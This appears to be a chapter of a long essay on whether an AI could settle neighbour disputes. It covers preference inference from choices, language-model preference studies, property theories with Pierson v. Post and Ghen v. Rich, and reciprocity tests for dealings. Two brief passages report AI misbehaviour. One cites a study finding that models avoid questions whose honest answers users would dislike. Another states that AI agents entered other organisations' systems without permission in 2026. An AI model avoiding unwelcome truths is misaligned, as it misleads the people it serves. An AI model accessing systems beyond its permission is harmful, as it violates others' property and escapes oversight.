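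P(*a*) = e^(β*U*(*a*)) ÷ the sum of e^(β*U*) over all the options

Here *U*(*a*) is how good option *a* is for the person, and β is how reliably the person picks good options. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best option. The machine starts with a range of guesses about *U*, uses the formula to calculate how likely the observed acts would be under each guess, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the acts better. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence.

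Suppose a woman cycles to work on 73 days out of 100 and drives on the rest. According to the formula, β multiplied by the difference in value between cycling and driving is about 1. She might like cycling much more (a difference of 10) and choose erratically (β = 0.1), or barely prefer it (a difference of 0.1) and choose very reliably (β = 10). The data would fit equally well if she preferred driving by 1 and tended to choose what she liked less (β = −1). We find that last explanation absurd because of what we already know about people, but no amount of watching her commute would rule it out.

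A machine can still learn something about decision errors if it observes enough varied choices and assumes that the errors take only certain forms. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on language models told to hold particular preferences while playing games. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game kept some predictive value in others. The instructions produced recognisable broad priorities, but the estimated weights varied between games. Since the weights varied even for players whose instructions were known, a decision-maker should be cautious about assigning exact weights to what two neighbours want.

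### How well language models infer what people want

Language models usually infer people's interests from their acts without an explicit formula, and the evidence suggests that they share the human tendency to assume people are more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices in thousands of pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain against an even chance of $10. They defined the rational choice as the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, its predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule. Its predictions for monkeys were less rational and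 closer to what the people had done.

Liu and colleagues then reversed the task, showing the models which set of objects someone had chosen and asking them to infer what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same 47 choices. This is impressive as imitation, but people also assume that others are more rational than they really are, so the model and people could easily share mistakes. A model with this bias might take the neighbour's impulsive purchase for a considered investment, and a human judge might make the same mistake.

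Tests with known preferences avoid this problem. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) simulated choosers with specified attitudes to risk and disappointment, and asked models to recommend new options for them. In the version revised in April 2026, recommendations improved as the models received more choice data, but unevenly. GPT learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion, Gemini did best with choosers who were strongly averse to disappointment, and Claude learned effectively across the widest range of choosers.

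Preferences that depend on the situation are harder to infer. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 756 histories in which a simulated user asks for help and reveals a preference indirectly, by commenting on drafts. In one, a researcher wants to stress classical methods when writing with Dr Chen, with whom she has disagreed, and computational methods when writing with Dr Park. Ten models read the earlier sessions and tried to infer what the user would want next. None exceeded 50% precision (the share of a model's inferences that were right) or 65% recall (the share of the user's actual requirements that it found). The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Each history contained enough evidence to work out the answer, which makes the test easier in that respect than a real dispute. Commenting on a draft also takes little effort, so the results are better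 evidence of how well models interpret hints than of how well they interpret people's investments.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, May 2026) reports a result that seems much more favourable. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans were given pairs of life stories, which varied in things like income and longevity, and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But GPT-5.4 had no information about what the person had done. It had learned what people generally want, which is a useful starting point but a risky replacement for evidence. For example, most people who borrow a trimmer don't want to keep it, but a decision-maker still has to find out whether a particular borrower does.

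### What a machine's own choices show

The same methods work on the machine's own choices. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied revealed preference to nearly 40 models. He asked them whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, to let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient, to use personal data without consent for society's benefit, to risk harm to a few to save many, and to restrict people's autonomy for the general welfare. The models answered each question on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

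Each model first answered freely, then went through 160 rounds in which Seror restricted its answers the way prices restrict a shopper. In one type of round, the answer to the question about truth counted double and the total had to come to 12, so agreeing one point more on truth meant agreeing two points less elsewhere. Other rounds doubled a different question, or reversed some of the scales because a model's ideal answer need not be the highest. To avoid arithmetic mistakes, Seror listed 100 random combinations that met the constraint and had the model pick one.

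Seror then calculated each model's critical cost efficiency index. The best score was 0.417, far below the 0.8 of the coffee drinker who contradicted himself, though the two scores are not really comparable. A model's favourite combination was often missing from the list of 100, which could force it to be inconsistent. He therefore compared each model with 1,000 sets of random picks from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random sets were at least as consistent.

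Seven models passed at the 5% level, and two of them, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, passed at 1%. Seror gives the total as 39 models, though his results list 37. About two of 37 would have passed at 5% by luck, so seven passes are evidence that some models have a pattern, but weak evidence about any particular model. For each of five other models, at least 95% of the random sets did as well or better. The test doesn't seem to detect moral sophistication, since Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, passed, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is hundreds of times larger, failed.

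Seror also estimated the ideal answers of the seven that passed. They ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5, and he describes them as neutral. But random answers would probably look neutral too, since reversing the scales pulls their average towards the middle. He says that consistency may come from imitating moral talk and does not show moral understanding.

By Rothbard's standard, this was hardly a study of revealed preference. He thought it absurd to try to discover people's rankings by asking them about abstract bundles, because their answers have no consequences for them. The same complaint applies to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles models state with what they choose in concrete scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that those scenarios were hypothetical. In their own study, 20 models chose between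 two tasks and then started on the one they had chosen.

Wang and colleagues found that models chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the person asking would not want to hear. With everything else equal, a model would pick the other question an estimated 86% of the time. More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although part of that trend reflects weaker models' tendency to choose an option by its position.

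A stable ranking is not enough to show that these models have interests. A chess program ranks moves very consistently, but losing is not bad for it. The institute's test also requires spending, and it is unclear what a model spends. The researchers paid the bill of about $800. The model gave up the other task, but that was a loss only if the task mattered to it.

A defender of machine interests could object that Rothbard's concert-goer also gave up only an alternative, and nobody doubts that he cared about his evening. This is a good objection, but our inference from his choice relies heavily on what we already believe. We know that people can have good and bad evenings, so we take the choice as evidence of which kind he expected. Rothbard assumes an actor with purposes, and Štěpán attributes the drive to acquire to humans and to animals with "any consciousness whatsoever". Because both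 start from these assumptions, their tests can help identify which interests a being has but cannot establish that it has any. Véliz would say that a model without feelings has none, while others think that preferences alone could give a being a welfare. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status.

The preferences would be important in a decision-maker even if nothing matters to the machine itself. A model that tends to avoid unwelcome truths is poorly suited to telling the neighbour that he should have returned the trimmer two months ago. All 20 models also ranked requests for an ethical judgement well below most other kinds of question.

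## Property and whose claim prevails

The woman and her neighbour both have a demonstrated interest in the hedge trimmer, so that alone doesn't settle who should have it. Giving it to whoever has put more into it would let people acquire others' belongings by adding to them without permission. If the trimmer had cost her £90 and he had fitted a £120 motor without asking, he could claim it as his own under that rule.

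Watching what people do now is not much more help. Rothbard (1982), in *The Ethics of Liberty*, imagines seeing one man grab another by the wrist and take the watch he is wearing. It could be a robbery, or the first man could be recovering a watch that the other stole from him. To tell which, an onlooker would need to know the watch's history and have a rule for which events in it matter. Theories of title supply competing rules.

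### Labour and first use

John Locke argued that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. By mixing that labour with something nobody owns, they come to own it too, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Rothbard accepts this argument without the proviso. To decide who owns a thing, he traces it back through sales and gifts to the first person who found it and put it to use. If every transfer since then was voluntary, the present holder has title.

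Rothbard defends this by elimination. When a sculptor turns clay into a statue, either the sculptor owns it, or some other group may take it, or everyone in the world owns an equal share. He rejects seizure by others as plainly unjust, and worldwide shares because they would in practice mean control by a small group. But his list leaves out the arrangement most sculptors live under, in which they own the statue and still owe tax when they sell it, so ruling out the two alternatives does not prove that ownership has to be absolute.

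His rule also excludes claims to unused land. He criticises what he calls the "Columbus complex", the idea that someone who lands on an empty continent can claim all of it. Even a man who walked round the whole coast would own only the boundary he had walked. A landowner has no valid title to any part of his estate that nobody has ever worked, so someone who bought an untouched forest to leave it untouched would not own it.

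Rothbard's rule for additions to someone else's property is relevant to the blade. If a man unknowingly buys a stolen car and fits a radio, the original owner gets the car back, but the buyer may take out his radio first. If he has repaired the engine instead, he cannot remove the repair and the owner owes him nothing, though he can sue the thief. By analogy, the neighbour could unscrew his £40 blade but could not keep the trimmer until she paid for the blade. If he wore out the old blade himself, he might have to replace it anyway.

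### Convention

David Hume thought that property rests on convention, like the one between two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. People notice that they all do better if each leaves the others' possessions alone. They come to expect this of one another, and the expectation becomes a rule. On this view, a decision-maker finds the owner by asking what rule the local people already follow and applying it to the facts.

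The hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed to study fights between animals, helps explain how such a rule can last. Two individuals both want a prize worth 4. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10 through injury, so each can expect (4 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, they get 2 each on average.

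Now suppose that whenever they meet, one of the two already holds the prize, and each is the holder half the time. Someone who respects possession fights when holding the prize and yields otherwise. Against such an opponent, each strategy earns the following.

| Strategy | When the opponent holds the prize | When the opponent is the newcomer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect possession | 0 | 4 | 2 |
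| Always fight | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Always yield | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When everyone else respects possession, nobody can do better by switching to always fighting or always yielding. Without an ownership rule, the population would settle at 40% fighters and 60% yielders, each earning 1.2 on average. Everyone does better than that under the rule, and no police force is needed as long as holders are willing to fight.

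But the opposite rule, that newcomers always fight and holders always yield, would be just as stable. The two middle columns change places and the averages stay the same, so followers of this rule earn 2 against one another, while those who always fight earn 0.5 against them and those who always yield earn 1. A lone person who respected possession would do worst. As a holder he would fight newcomers who fought back, and as a newcomer he would yield to holders who also yielded, for an average of (−3 + 2) ÷ 2 = −0.5.

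The game explains why a convention survives once people have it, but it doesn't show that respecting possession is the right convention. The best reason to prefer respecting possession is that nobody would sharpen a blade or plant a hedge if the next person to arrive could take it. That argument depends on a view about what makes life go well, as well as on the convention's stability.

Respecting possession stops being the best strategy in this game when the prize is worth more than the loss from an injury. With a prize of 12 and the same loss of 10, someone who always fought would earn 6.5 against people who respect possession, but those people would earn only 6 against one another.

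Conventions can change when the value of things changes. The main evidence for this in an essay from a Harvard Ames Foundation casebook is the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on the Montagnais, who lived around Quebec. She found that private rights in land developed in step with the commercial fur trade, in both time and place. The essay's explanation is that nobody gains by sparing animals that others are free to hunt.

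Some philosophers went further than Hume and made ownership depend entirely on law. *Essentialist Legal Definition of Property* (2019) quotes Jeremy Bentham's claim that property and law "are born together, and die together". Michael Huemer gives two counterexamples in a paper excerpted by Econlib, an economics website. In the first, a traveller beyond the reach of any government finds a hermit's hut, eats the hermit's food and paints the hut for fun. If ownership requires law, he has not violated the hermit's property rights. The second is that if law or convention were enough for a moral claim of ownership, anyone who helped a slave escape from the American South would have been a thief.

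Slavery seems the more decisive example, because it counts against relying on convention as well as law. Hume's defenders can reply that he valued property because it benefits everyone who lives under it, and that enslaved people received no such benefit. This reply is reasonable, but it judges conventions by whether they benefit everyone, so the decision-maker can no longer just find out which conventions people follow and enforce them.

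### Productive use and a claim others can understand

The legal scholar Eric Claeys tries to keep what is plausible in Locke's account of property while giving more weight to the needs of non-owners. Claeys (2025) argues in *Property's Elements and Scope* that someone acquires a right to a resource by using it productively and claiming it in terms others will understand. Either of two provisos can override that right. The sufficiency proviso applies if the owner's use leaves others without enough of that type of resource for their own needs. The necessity proviso applies if someone needs the resource to avert a serious threat to life or property.

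Claeys explains the reasoning in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Natural Property Rights*. He charitably reads Locke's "labour" as productive use. Owners must communicate their claims because they are asking other people to keep off, and people can't do that unless they can tell what is taken. For necessity, he cites two American cases about docks in storms. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a family tied their boat to a private dock, an employee of the owner cast it loose, and the court held that the owner could be liable for the harm that followed. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a ship stayed at a dock through a storm and battered it, and the shipowner had to pay for the damage. Together, the cases suggest that people in danger may use what belongs to others but should pay for any harm they do.

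Claeys's procedure has four elements: a use, a signal, the supply left for others, and any emergency. He acknowledges that it needs judgement at every point. He thinks officials can only occasionally apply the natural right like a recipe. More often they have to consult it as a standard, as legislators consult the right to bodily safety when setting a speed limit. A machine could not reach a verdict from these elements unless someone had already decided what counts as a productive use or a sufficient supply.

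### Whatever people defend

The Natural Law Institute counts as property whatever people defend, and Štěpán holds that an owner depends on other men to accept his claim, leave the thing alone and help protect it. On this view, a decision-maker settles who owns a thing by asking who has invested in it and whose claim the group upholds.

This is a plausible account of how property comes to exist, and the hawk-dove game partly supports it, since respect for possession in that game depends on holders being ready to fight. But an account of which claims people enforce may not show which claims they ought to respect. In Mississippi in 1850, slaveholders had invested heavily in owning people, defended their claims with violence, and had the support of courts and neighbours. By the institute's definition, the people they enslaved were property. That may be an accurate description of how Mississippi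 worked, but it gives nobody a reason to return a man who has escaped.

One of the institute's two answers is that the definition was never meant to give such a reason. Štěpán writes that his account is descriptive up to a certain point, after which he openly recommends a system of law. Under that system, an interest does not count as property if it violates someone else's. He lists a person's body among people's interests, so a defender can say that the recommended law would forbid slavery.

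That is a fair answer to the charge of confusing description with recommendation, but it does not help a decision-maker choose between conflicting interests. The slaveholder defended his claim more effectively than the enslaved man could defend his body, so something other than defence has to explain why the enslaved man's interest in his body comes first. The same problem arises in ordinary disputes when two people have invested in one thing, because each person's interest can violate the other's. A rule that the earlier interest wins would often settle these disputes, but Štěpán's essay does not include such a rule.

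The institute's other answer replaces moral obligation with personal advantage. For Štěpán, the first question of ethics is why I shouldn't kill you and take your stuff, and the only possible answer is that I will do better if I don't. He criticises libertarians for appealing to the prosperity of society as a whole, because that gives no particular person a reason to behave. He argues that men who benefit from a property norm punish or remove those who break it, which makes it advantageous to respect the norm.

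This answer works for a thief who expects to be caught. But suppose the woman is old and has no friends nearby, and the neighbour knows she will never go to court. He will do better by keeping the trimmer, so this answer gives him no reason to return it. Most of us would say he has wronged her all the more. The answer is even less useful to someone deciding the dispute. If the other residents of the street will support whoever wins, the decision-maker cannot choose the winner by asking whom they will support.

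### A fox on Long Island

A dispute over a fox is a good test of these rules because nobody owned the fox to begin with. The common law gives an unowned thing to the first person to possess it, but Open Casebook's *Allocation* points out that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as possession, and even about what it means to be first.

The Ames Foundation's *Establishing the Distinction Between Meus and Tuus* reprints *Pierson v. Post*, which New York's Supreme Court decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds over wild, unoccupied land. Jesse Pierson saw the chase, killed the fox to stop Post from catching it, and carried it off. Post sued and won in a local court, and Pierson took the case to the Supreme Court.

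Both sides in *Pierson v. Post* agreed that a hunter acquires a wild animal only by "occupancy", or taking possession of it, but they disagreed about which acts count. Judge Tompkins, for the majority, ruled that chasing is not enough. A hunter need not have the animal in his hands, but he must have deprived it of its liberty and brought it within his "certain control", for example by trapping it in a net or by mortally wounding it and keeping up the pursuit. Tompkins wanted a rule that would preserve peace and order, and he feared endless quarrels if people could sue over an animal they had merely seen or chased first. Pierson might have been discourteous, but Post had not lost anything that was legally his, so the court reversed the judgment Post had won.

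Judge Livingston dissented. He would have given the fox to a hunter who was within reach of it or had a "reasonable prospect" of taking it, as Post did. He thought the law should encourage people to kill foxes because they raid farms, and that nobody would keep hounds and ride all day if a "saucy intruder" could take the animal at the end. He said the case should have gone to a panel of sportsmen, who would have settled it promptly. He also cited an emperor's compromise, under which a beast chased by large hounds belonged to the hunter but one chased only by beagles went to whoever caught it. Post's hounds were apparently large, so that rule would also have given him the fox.

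Tompkins's rule is clearer than Livingston's, though less clear than Tompkins suggests, since hunters can also argue about whether a wound was mortal. Livingston's rule gives more weight to useful effort. Neither judge had evidence that his rule would lead to fewer quarrels or to more foxes being killed.

| Rule | Fact that decides | Who gets the fox |
|---|---|---|
| Locke's labour | Who first put labour into catching it | Post |
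| Rothbard's first use | Who first found it and put it to use | Probably Pierson |
| Hume's convention | What hunters in that place expect | Post, if Livingston was right about sportsmen |
| Claeys's elements | Productive use, and a claim that others understand | Open to argument |
| The institute's defended property | Whose claim others uphold | Post after the trial, Pierson after the appeal |

Locke discussed almost the same case and thought a hunted hare belongs to whoever is chasing it. Rothbard's version probably favours Pierson, because Post had found the fox but had not yet used it. Both theories base ownership on mixing labour with nature, but they appear to differ on how much labour is enough.

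Hume's view also helps Post's case, because he thought it unjust to seize a hare that another man has run to exhaustion, though Hume's theory gives local practice more weight than his own opinion. On Claeys's elements, Post communicated his claim about as clearly as possible, and Pierson understood it. It is harder to say whether chasing an animal already counts as using it productively. Someone who stressed certainty could also argue that a chase is a poor signal in general, because others cannot easily tell a serious pursuit from a hopeless one.

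The institute's rule cannot settle the case in advance. By one historian's account, each side spent over a thousand pounds on the lawsuit, and the two young men's fathers may have been behind it. Both sides defended a claim at great expense, and nobody could have known which claim the community would uphold until the judges ruled.

A later dispute shows how much local practice can matter. CALI's *Acquisition by Possession* reprints *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), about a whale that Ghen shot off Cape Cod. Whales of this kind sank when killed and surfaced a few days later. By local custom, a whale belonged to the crew whose marked lance had killed it, and anyone who found it on a beach sent word and received a small reward. Ellis found Ghen's whale 17 miles away but sold it at auction to Rich without sending word.

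The judge upheld the custom because the whalers had done the only thing they could do to claim such an animal, and nobody would hunt whales if a chance finder could keep the catch. A decision-maker that had the general rule of first possession but no information about Cape Cod whaling customs might well have given the whale to Ellis, and therefore to Rich.

Customs differed even among whalers. In the Arctic, a whale belonged to the crew whose harpoon was in it, even if another crew captured it. In these cases, custom decided who owned a whale only after a judge had found the custom reasonable. One judge doubted a supposed rule that let finders keep a drifting whale unless the crew that had killed it arrived before the finders cut it up, because this rule would encourage fraud.

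### Where an invasion begins

Knowing who owns a thing is of limited use without knowing what the owner can forbid. Huemer borrows an example from the economist David Friedman, in which firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house violates the neighbour's property rights, but switching on a lamp does not, even if some of its light reaches his wall. The two acts differ physically only in the number and energy of the photons. Somewhere between them, light starts to violate property rights, and Huemer finds it implausible that natural law fixes the exact point.

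In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Rothbard argues that an invasion is a boundary crossing that interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property. If people can see, smell or touch what crosses, as with smoke, it is normally an invasion in itself. If they cannot sense it, as with radio waves, the owner has to prove harm. Someone who was making smoke or noise before the neighbours arrived may also have earned a right to continue.

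An essay from FEE, a libertarian foundation, argues that Rothbard didn't add this just to save his theory, because he had developed his principles of liability and proof before he considered radio waves. But the economist Gene Callahan, quoted in Consulting by RPM's *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard's Critics Actually Read* (2015), accuses Rothbard of forgetting that value is subjective. If an owner hates the thought of radio waves passing through his bedroom, why should Rothbard decide that they don't interfere with his enjoyment? Rothbard's view that people have a right to the physical integrity of their property, but not to its value, is a partial reply. It lets him dismiss mere dislike, but it makes the word "enjoyment" harder to explain.

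The lamp is a more serious problem for Rothbard than radio waves, because the neighbour can see its light. His treatment of noise suggests how he would respond. He says that nobody has a right to live as if in a soundproofed room, and that only excessive noise counts, "however vague the concept". He quotes with approval a legal standard that depends on the surrounding area, the time of day, and a person of ordinary sensibilities. This is sensible, but it relies on local convention to settle what his principles were supposed to settle.

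Deciding how much someone owns raises the same difficulty. Rothbard thinks first use gives a person the whole "technological unit" of a resource, but he leaves experts to determine its size. His example is the American law of the 1860s that gave settlers 160 acres, which turned out to be far too little for grazing on dry prairie. He favours giving landowners a zone of airspace high enough for full use of the land below. Huemer seems right that moral principles settle some broad questions about property and leave many details to law and custom.

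### Stolen things and people who own nothing

Respecting present possession would reward a successful thief, so a rule of title has to depend on how the property was acquired. Rothbard's rules for this could almost be written as a program, and he again uses a watch as his example.

| What the decision-maker can establish | Who gets the watch |
|---|---|
| Nobody can show that it was stolen | The present holder |
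| It was stolen, and the victim or an heir is known | The victim or heir, without compensation to the holder |
| It was stolen, no victim or heir is known, and the holder is innocent | The present holder |
| It was stolen, no victim or heir is known, and the holder is the thief | The next person to take it and use it |

Rothbard applies these rules to land and governments as well. If a king who had seized his country's land dissolved the state and divided the land between himself and eleven relatives, the people could take it back, even if the family claimed it as private property. He also argues that slaveholders deserved no compensation for freeing their slaves, and quotes an English liberal who thought the slaves should have been compensated instead.

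The rules have the uncomfortable consequence that a family can keep a stolen field because the thieves killed the victims and burned the records. If the victims' descendants survive and have papers, the family loses the field, even ten generations after the theft, along with any building it cannot move. Rothbard could reply that giving the field to a stranger would not help the dead, and that people need proof before they take land from those who live on it. Both points are reasonable, but they are better reasons for leaving the present holders alone than for saying that they have a just title. For most land the history is not accurate, and Karl Widerquist, a critic of such theories, argues that first labour is then worthless as a basis for ownership.

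Even a history in which all property was justly acquired would still leave the problem of people who own nothing. In *The Problem of Property*, Widerquist argues that a right must be reciprocal or it is only a privilege. Ownership of one's body is reciprocal, since everyone has a body and can respect other people's. Unequal ownership of land and goods does not seem to be, because it gives some people control of what everyone needs to live, so the rest have to work for them. People without property also have to respect other people's and get very little in return. Adapting a line from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, Widerquist describes the owner's offer as "You should respect my property for I would respect yours if you had any."

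In the hawk-dove game, respecting possession earned 2 on average only because each player was the holder half the time. A player who is never the holder gets 0 by yielding and −3 by fighting, so he still yields, but he does so out of fear and gets none of the benefit. If the prize is food he needs to survive and is worth 20 to him, fighting earns (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5, and he no longer has even a selfish reason to respect the owner.

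Rothbard answers that the rule is the same for everyone, because anyone may claim unused land. He adds that a right to three meals a day could not hold for all people at all times, since some societies have been unable to provide them. The first argument was stronger when there was unused land worth having. The second shows that the right is not universal, but a society with plenty of food could still owe its members a meal.

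Claeys takes the problem more seriously, because his provisos limit what owners can keep from others. Widerquist would treat taxes and regulations as part of what owners owe for controlling resources that other people must do without, and would use the revenue to pay everyone the highest basic income the economy can sustain. A decision-maker can accept his point about reciprocity without adopting that policy. If it requires dealings to be reciprocal but takes any existing distribution of property as its baseline, it may approve bargains that people accept only because they own nothing.

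### What a machine would need

In most disputes a machine would need records more than a theory of property. The woman's receipt and her message offering to lend the trimmer for the weekend would establish her title under nearly every rule. But records favour people whose holdings are documented. Huemer's hermit has no deed to his hut, and a machine that assumed people without paperwork had no title would side with him less often than it should.

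The machine would also need to know local conventions, including unwritten ones. Some neighbours expect a borrower who wears out a blade to replace it without being asked, while others expect to split the cost. Ghen's case suggests that the machine should look for a local convention before applying a general rule, and should check that the convention is reasonable before enforcing it. If the two neighbours come from places with different conventions, the machine would also need a rule for choosing which convention to apply.

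Someone has to give the machine thresholds for light, noise and smoke, or a way to find them. Local law often provides a number or a standard. Where it does not, the machine can find out what people nearby ordinarily tolerate. But if it picks a figure itself, it adds its own preference.

Finally, it needs a rule for necessity. If a tree fell on the woman's car with a child inside and the trimmer was the only tool within reach, the neighbour could use it without permission, and a machine that told him to wait for her consent would be dangerous. He would still have to pay for the trimmer if he broke it. The rule should specify how serious the threat must be, whether there was time to ask, and who pays afterwards, or people will claim an emergency when taking the property is merely convenient.

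Researchers have put many moral and legal cases to language models, but these usually mix ownership with other considerations, so the results reveal little about which rule of title a model applies. The fox case would be a better test if testers changed one fact at a time. Post could start far behind the fox, then come within reach of it, then wound it, then trap it in a net. A model that follows a rule should change its verdict at most once, and the point where it changes would indicate which rule. Testers could then add a local custom, as in the whale case, and see whether the model takes it into account.

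Passing such a test would show that a model can work out who owns what, but not that it would leave other people's things alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models behind those agents could almost certainly have explained why this is wrong, so the ability to state a norm about property is weak evidence that a machine will follow it.

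## Reciprocity as a test of dealings between people

Ownership of the hedge trimmer determines what the neighbour has to return, but not whether the loan, the two extra months and the new blade were fair dealings. The third step of the standard addresses that question. The Natural Law Institute's version of this step is a checklist that a decision-maker applies to one dealing at a time.

### Six criteria

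Štěpán requires exchanges between citizens to be voluntary, fully informed and warrantied. He adds that an exchange should be productive, impose nothing on outsiders and be free of hazards, though he considers these three conditions redundant. Courts already test for most of these conditions under other names.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence a decider would need | Closest legal doctrine |
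|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Every interested party consented, and nobody obtained consent by threatening a person's body, property, relationships or reputation | Who had an interest, what each agreed to, any threats | Duress, undue influence |
| Exhaustively informed | Each side told the other what it needed to know, especially about costs and risks | What each side knew and said, and whether the missing fact would have changed the deal | Misrepresentation, fraudulent concealment |
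| Warrantied | The seller makes good any loss caused by his error or irresponsibility | The size of the loss, its cause, and whether the seller can pay | Breach of warranty, negligence, product liability |
| Productive | Each party sees a gain in the exchange | What each gave up and expected to get | Consideration, loosely, though courts rarely ask whether the price was good |
| No cost to outsiders | Nobody else under the same law bears a cost | Who else the dealing affected, and how much | Nuisance, negligence |
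| Free of hazards | Nobody baits people into what they would regret if they understood it | What the person understood, and known risks such as addiction | Failure to warn, unconscionability |

The law usually requires less than this. In many legal systems, a private seller may keep quiet about a fault if he does not lie about it or cover it up, whereas Štěpán expects him to volunteer it.

The first criterion depends heavily on who counts as an interested party, because each person the first step of the standard identifies could have a veto. Štěpán asks, without answering, whether a couple's relatives should have some say in the marriage because it affects the future of their families. If they should, an uncle's objection could make a marriage fail the test.

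Štěpán thinks the last three conditions are redundant because nobody would knowingly and willingly make an exchange that leaves them worse off, and because harm to outsiders is an involuntary, uninformed exchange with them. The second reason holds only if outsiders are among those whose consent the first criterion requires. The hazards condition does not look redundant. His examples are drugs, pornography and video games, but someone who has read every warning about a drug and still buys it has been informed. A decision-maker that blocked the sale would be adding its own view of what is good for the buyer.

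The institute also has a shorter rule that gives different results. In *NLI Talking Points*, a set of answers for staff to use in interviews, Doolittle says an action is illegal if it imposes costs on others "without their consent or compensation". Because of the "or", the neighbour could keep the trimmer as long as he paid for it. That suits emergencies, like the boat tied to a stranger's dock in a storm, but in everyday dealings it would force owners to sell to anyone who paid. The checklist is better for everyday dealings because it requires both consent and cover against loss.

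### A van with a faulty gearbox

A man asks £6,000 for a van and hides a gearbox fault that would cost £2,000 to repair. The buyer values a sound van at £7,000, so this one is worth £5,000 to him. He pays the asking price and loses £1,000.

The sale clearly fails on information. It also fails on warranty unless the seller pays for the damage. It fails on hazards because the buyer would have regretted the purchase if he had understood it. It counts as voluntary, since Štěpán defines coercion by threats and the seller made none. Lawyers would generally disagree, because they treat a lie that matters to the buyer as undermining his consent. Whether the sale was productive depends on when it is judged, because Štěpán's wording refers to "perceived interests" and on the day of the sale the buyer thought he was £1,000 better off. Outsiders are unaffected unless the gearbox fails on a motorway.

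If the seller discloses the fault, the most the buyer will pay falls from £7,000 to £5,000. Whether they still trade depends on the least the seller would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) calls these limits reservation prices and explains that any price between them benefits both sides. If the seller's limit is £4,000, a price of £4,500 splits the gain evenly.

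| Dealing | Buyer pays | Worth to the buyer of what he has | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault hidden, no warranty | £6,000 | £5,000 | −£1,000 | £2,000 |
| Fault disclosed | £4,500 | £5,000 | £500 | £500 |
| Fault hidden, seller repairs it under warranty | £6,000 | £7,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Fault hidden, seller takes the van back and refunds | £0 | nothing | £0 | £0 |

The gains in each of the first three rows add up to £1,000. A decision-maker that judged deals only by their total gain would have no objection to the lie, which changes who gets the gain but not its size. The checklist protects the buyer from that reasoning, but it gives no reason to prefer £4,500 to £4,950, since both parties gain at either price. The lie can also reduce the total. If the van was worth £5,500 to the seller, an honest sale would never have happened, and the dishonest one leaves the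 buyer and seller £500 worse off between them.

A warranty removes the motive for hiding the fault. A seller who knows the gearbox will fail also knows that he will have to spend £2,000 on it, which leaves him with £4,000. He would do better to disclose the fault and sell for £4,500. This works only if the buyer can find the seller afterwards and the seller has the money.

The case is less clear if neither man knew about the fault and no reasonable inspection would have found it. Štěpán's warranty covers the seller's error or irresponsibility, and there was none, so the buyer bears the loss. That can be fair if the price reflects the risk. If one such van in ten needs the £2,000 repair, the average cost is £200 per van, and a buyer who knows he bears the risk can ask for roughly that much off the price.

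### Becker's virtue and the Golden Rule

In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher Lawrence Becker (1986) argues that reciprocity is a basic virtue, a settled disposition rather than a test for single exchanges. A reviewer quoted by the publisher of a later edition (Becker, 1990) describes this disposition as making a suitable return for benefits, resisting harm instead of retaliating for it, and making restitution for harm one has caused. Schmidtz (2012), in *What Is Reciprocity?*, quotes Becker's claim that the requirements of reciprocity have "presumptive authority over many competing considerations", but gives reciprocity a smaller role, as one of several principles in a theory of justice.

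The Golden Rule is to treat other people as you would want to be treated in their place. It requires no record of past favours and no contract, only imagination. Relying on imagination is also its weakness. Kant objected that a convict could use the rule to argue against the judge who sentences him, because the judge would not want to go to prison either.

Suppose a woman is selling a van in good condition and a dealer has offered her £4,500. An older friend wants it so that he can visit his wife in a care home, but he can afford only £3,000. He once spent three days mending her roof for free, work worth about £600. The checklist allows her to sell to the dealer and disregard the roof repair, because the sale is voluntary and informed and takes nothing that belongs to her friend. On Becker's account, she owes her friend a suitable return, perhaps £600 off the price or the same value in some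 other form. The Golden Rule seems to require her to accept the £3,000 whether or not he had mended her roof, since she would want that in his position.

A decision-maker that relies on the checklist will have no answer to many quarrels between neighbours, though a defender can fairly say that the checklist only separates permissible dealings from impermissible ones and was never meant to cover gratitude. Becker's standard covers more but is harder to apply. In his encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity*, which shares its title with his book, Becker lists how to measure proportion and fittingness among the contested questions, and reports that philosophers disagree about whether people owe a return for every good they receive or only for those they invited.

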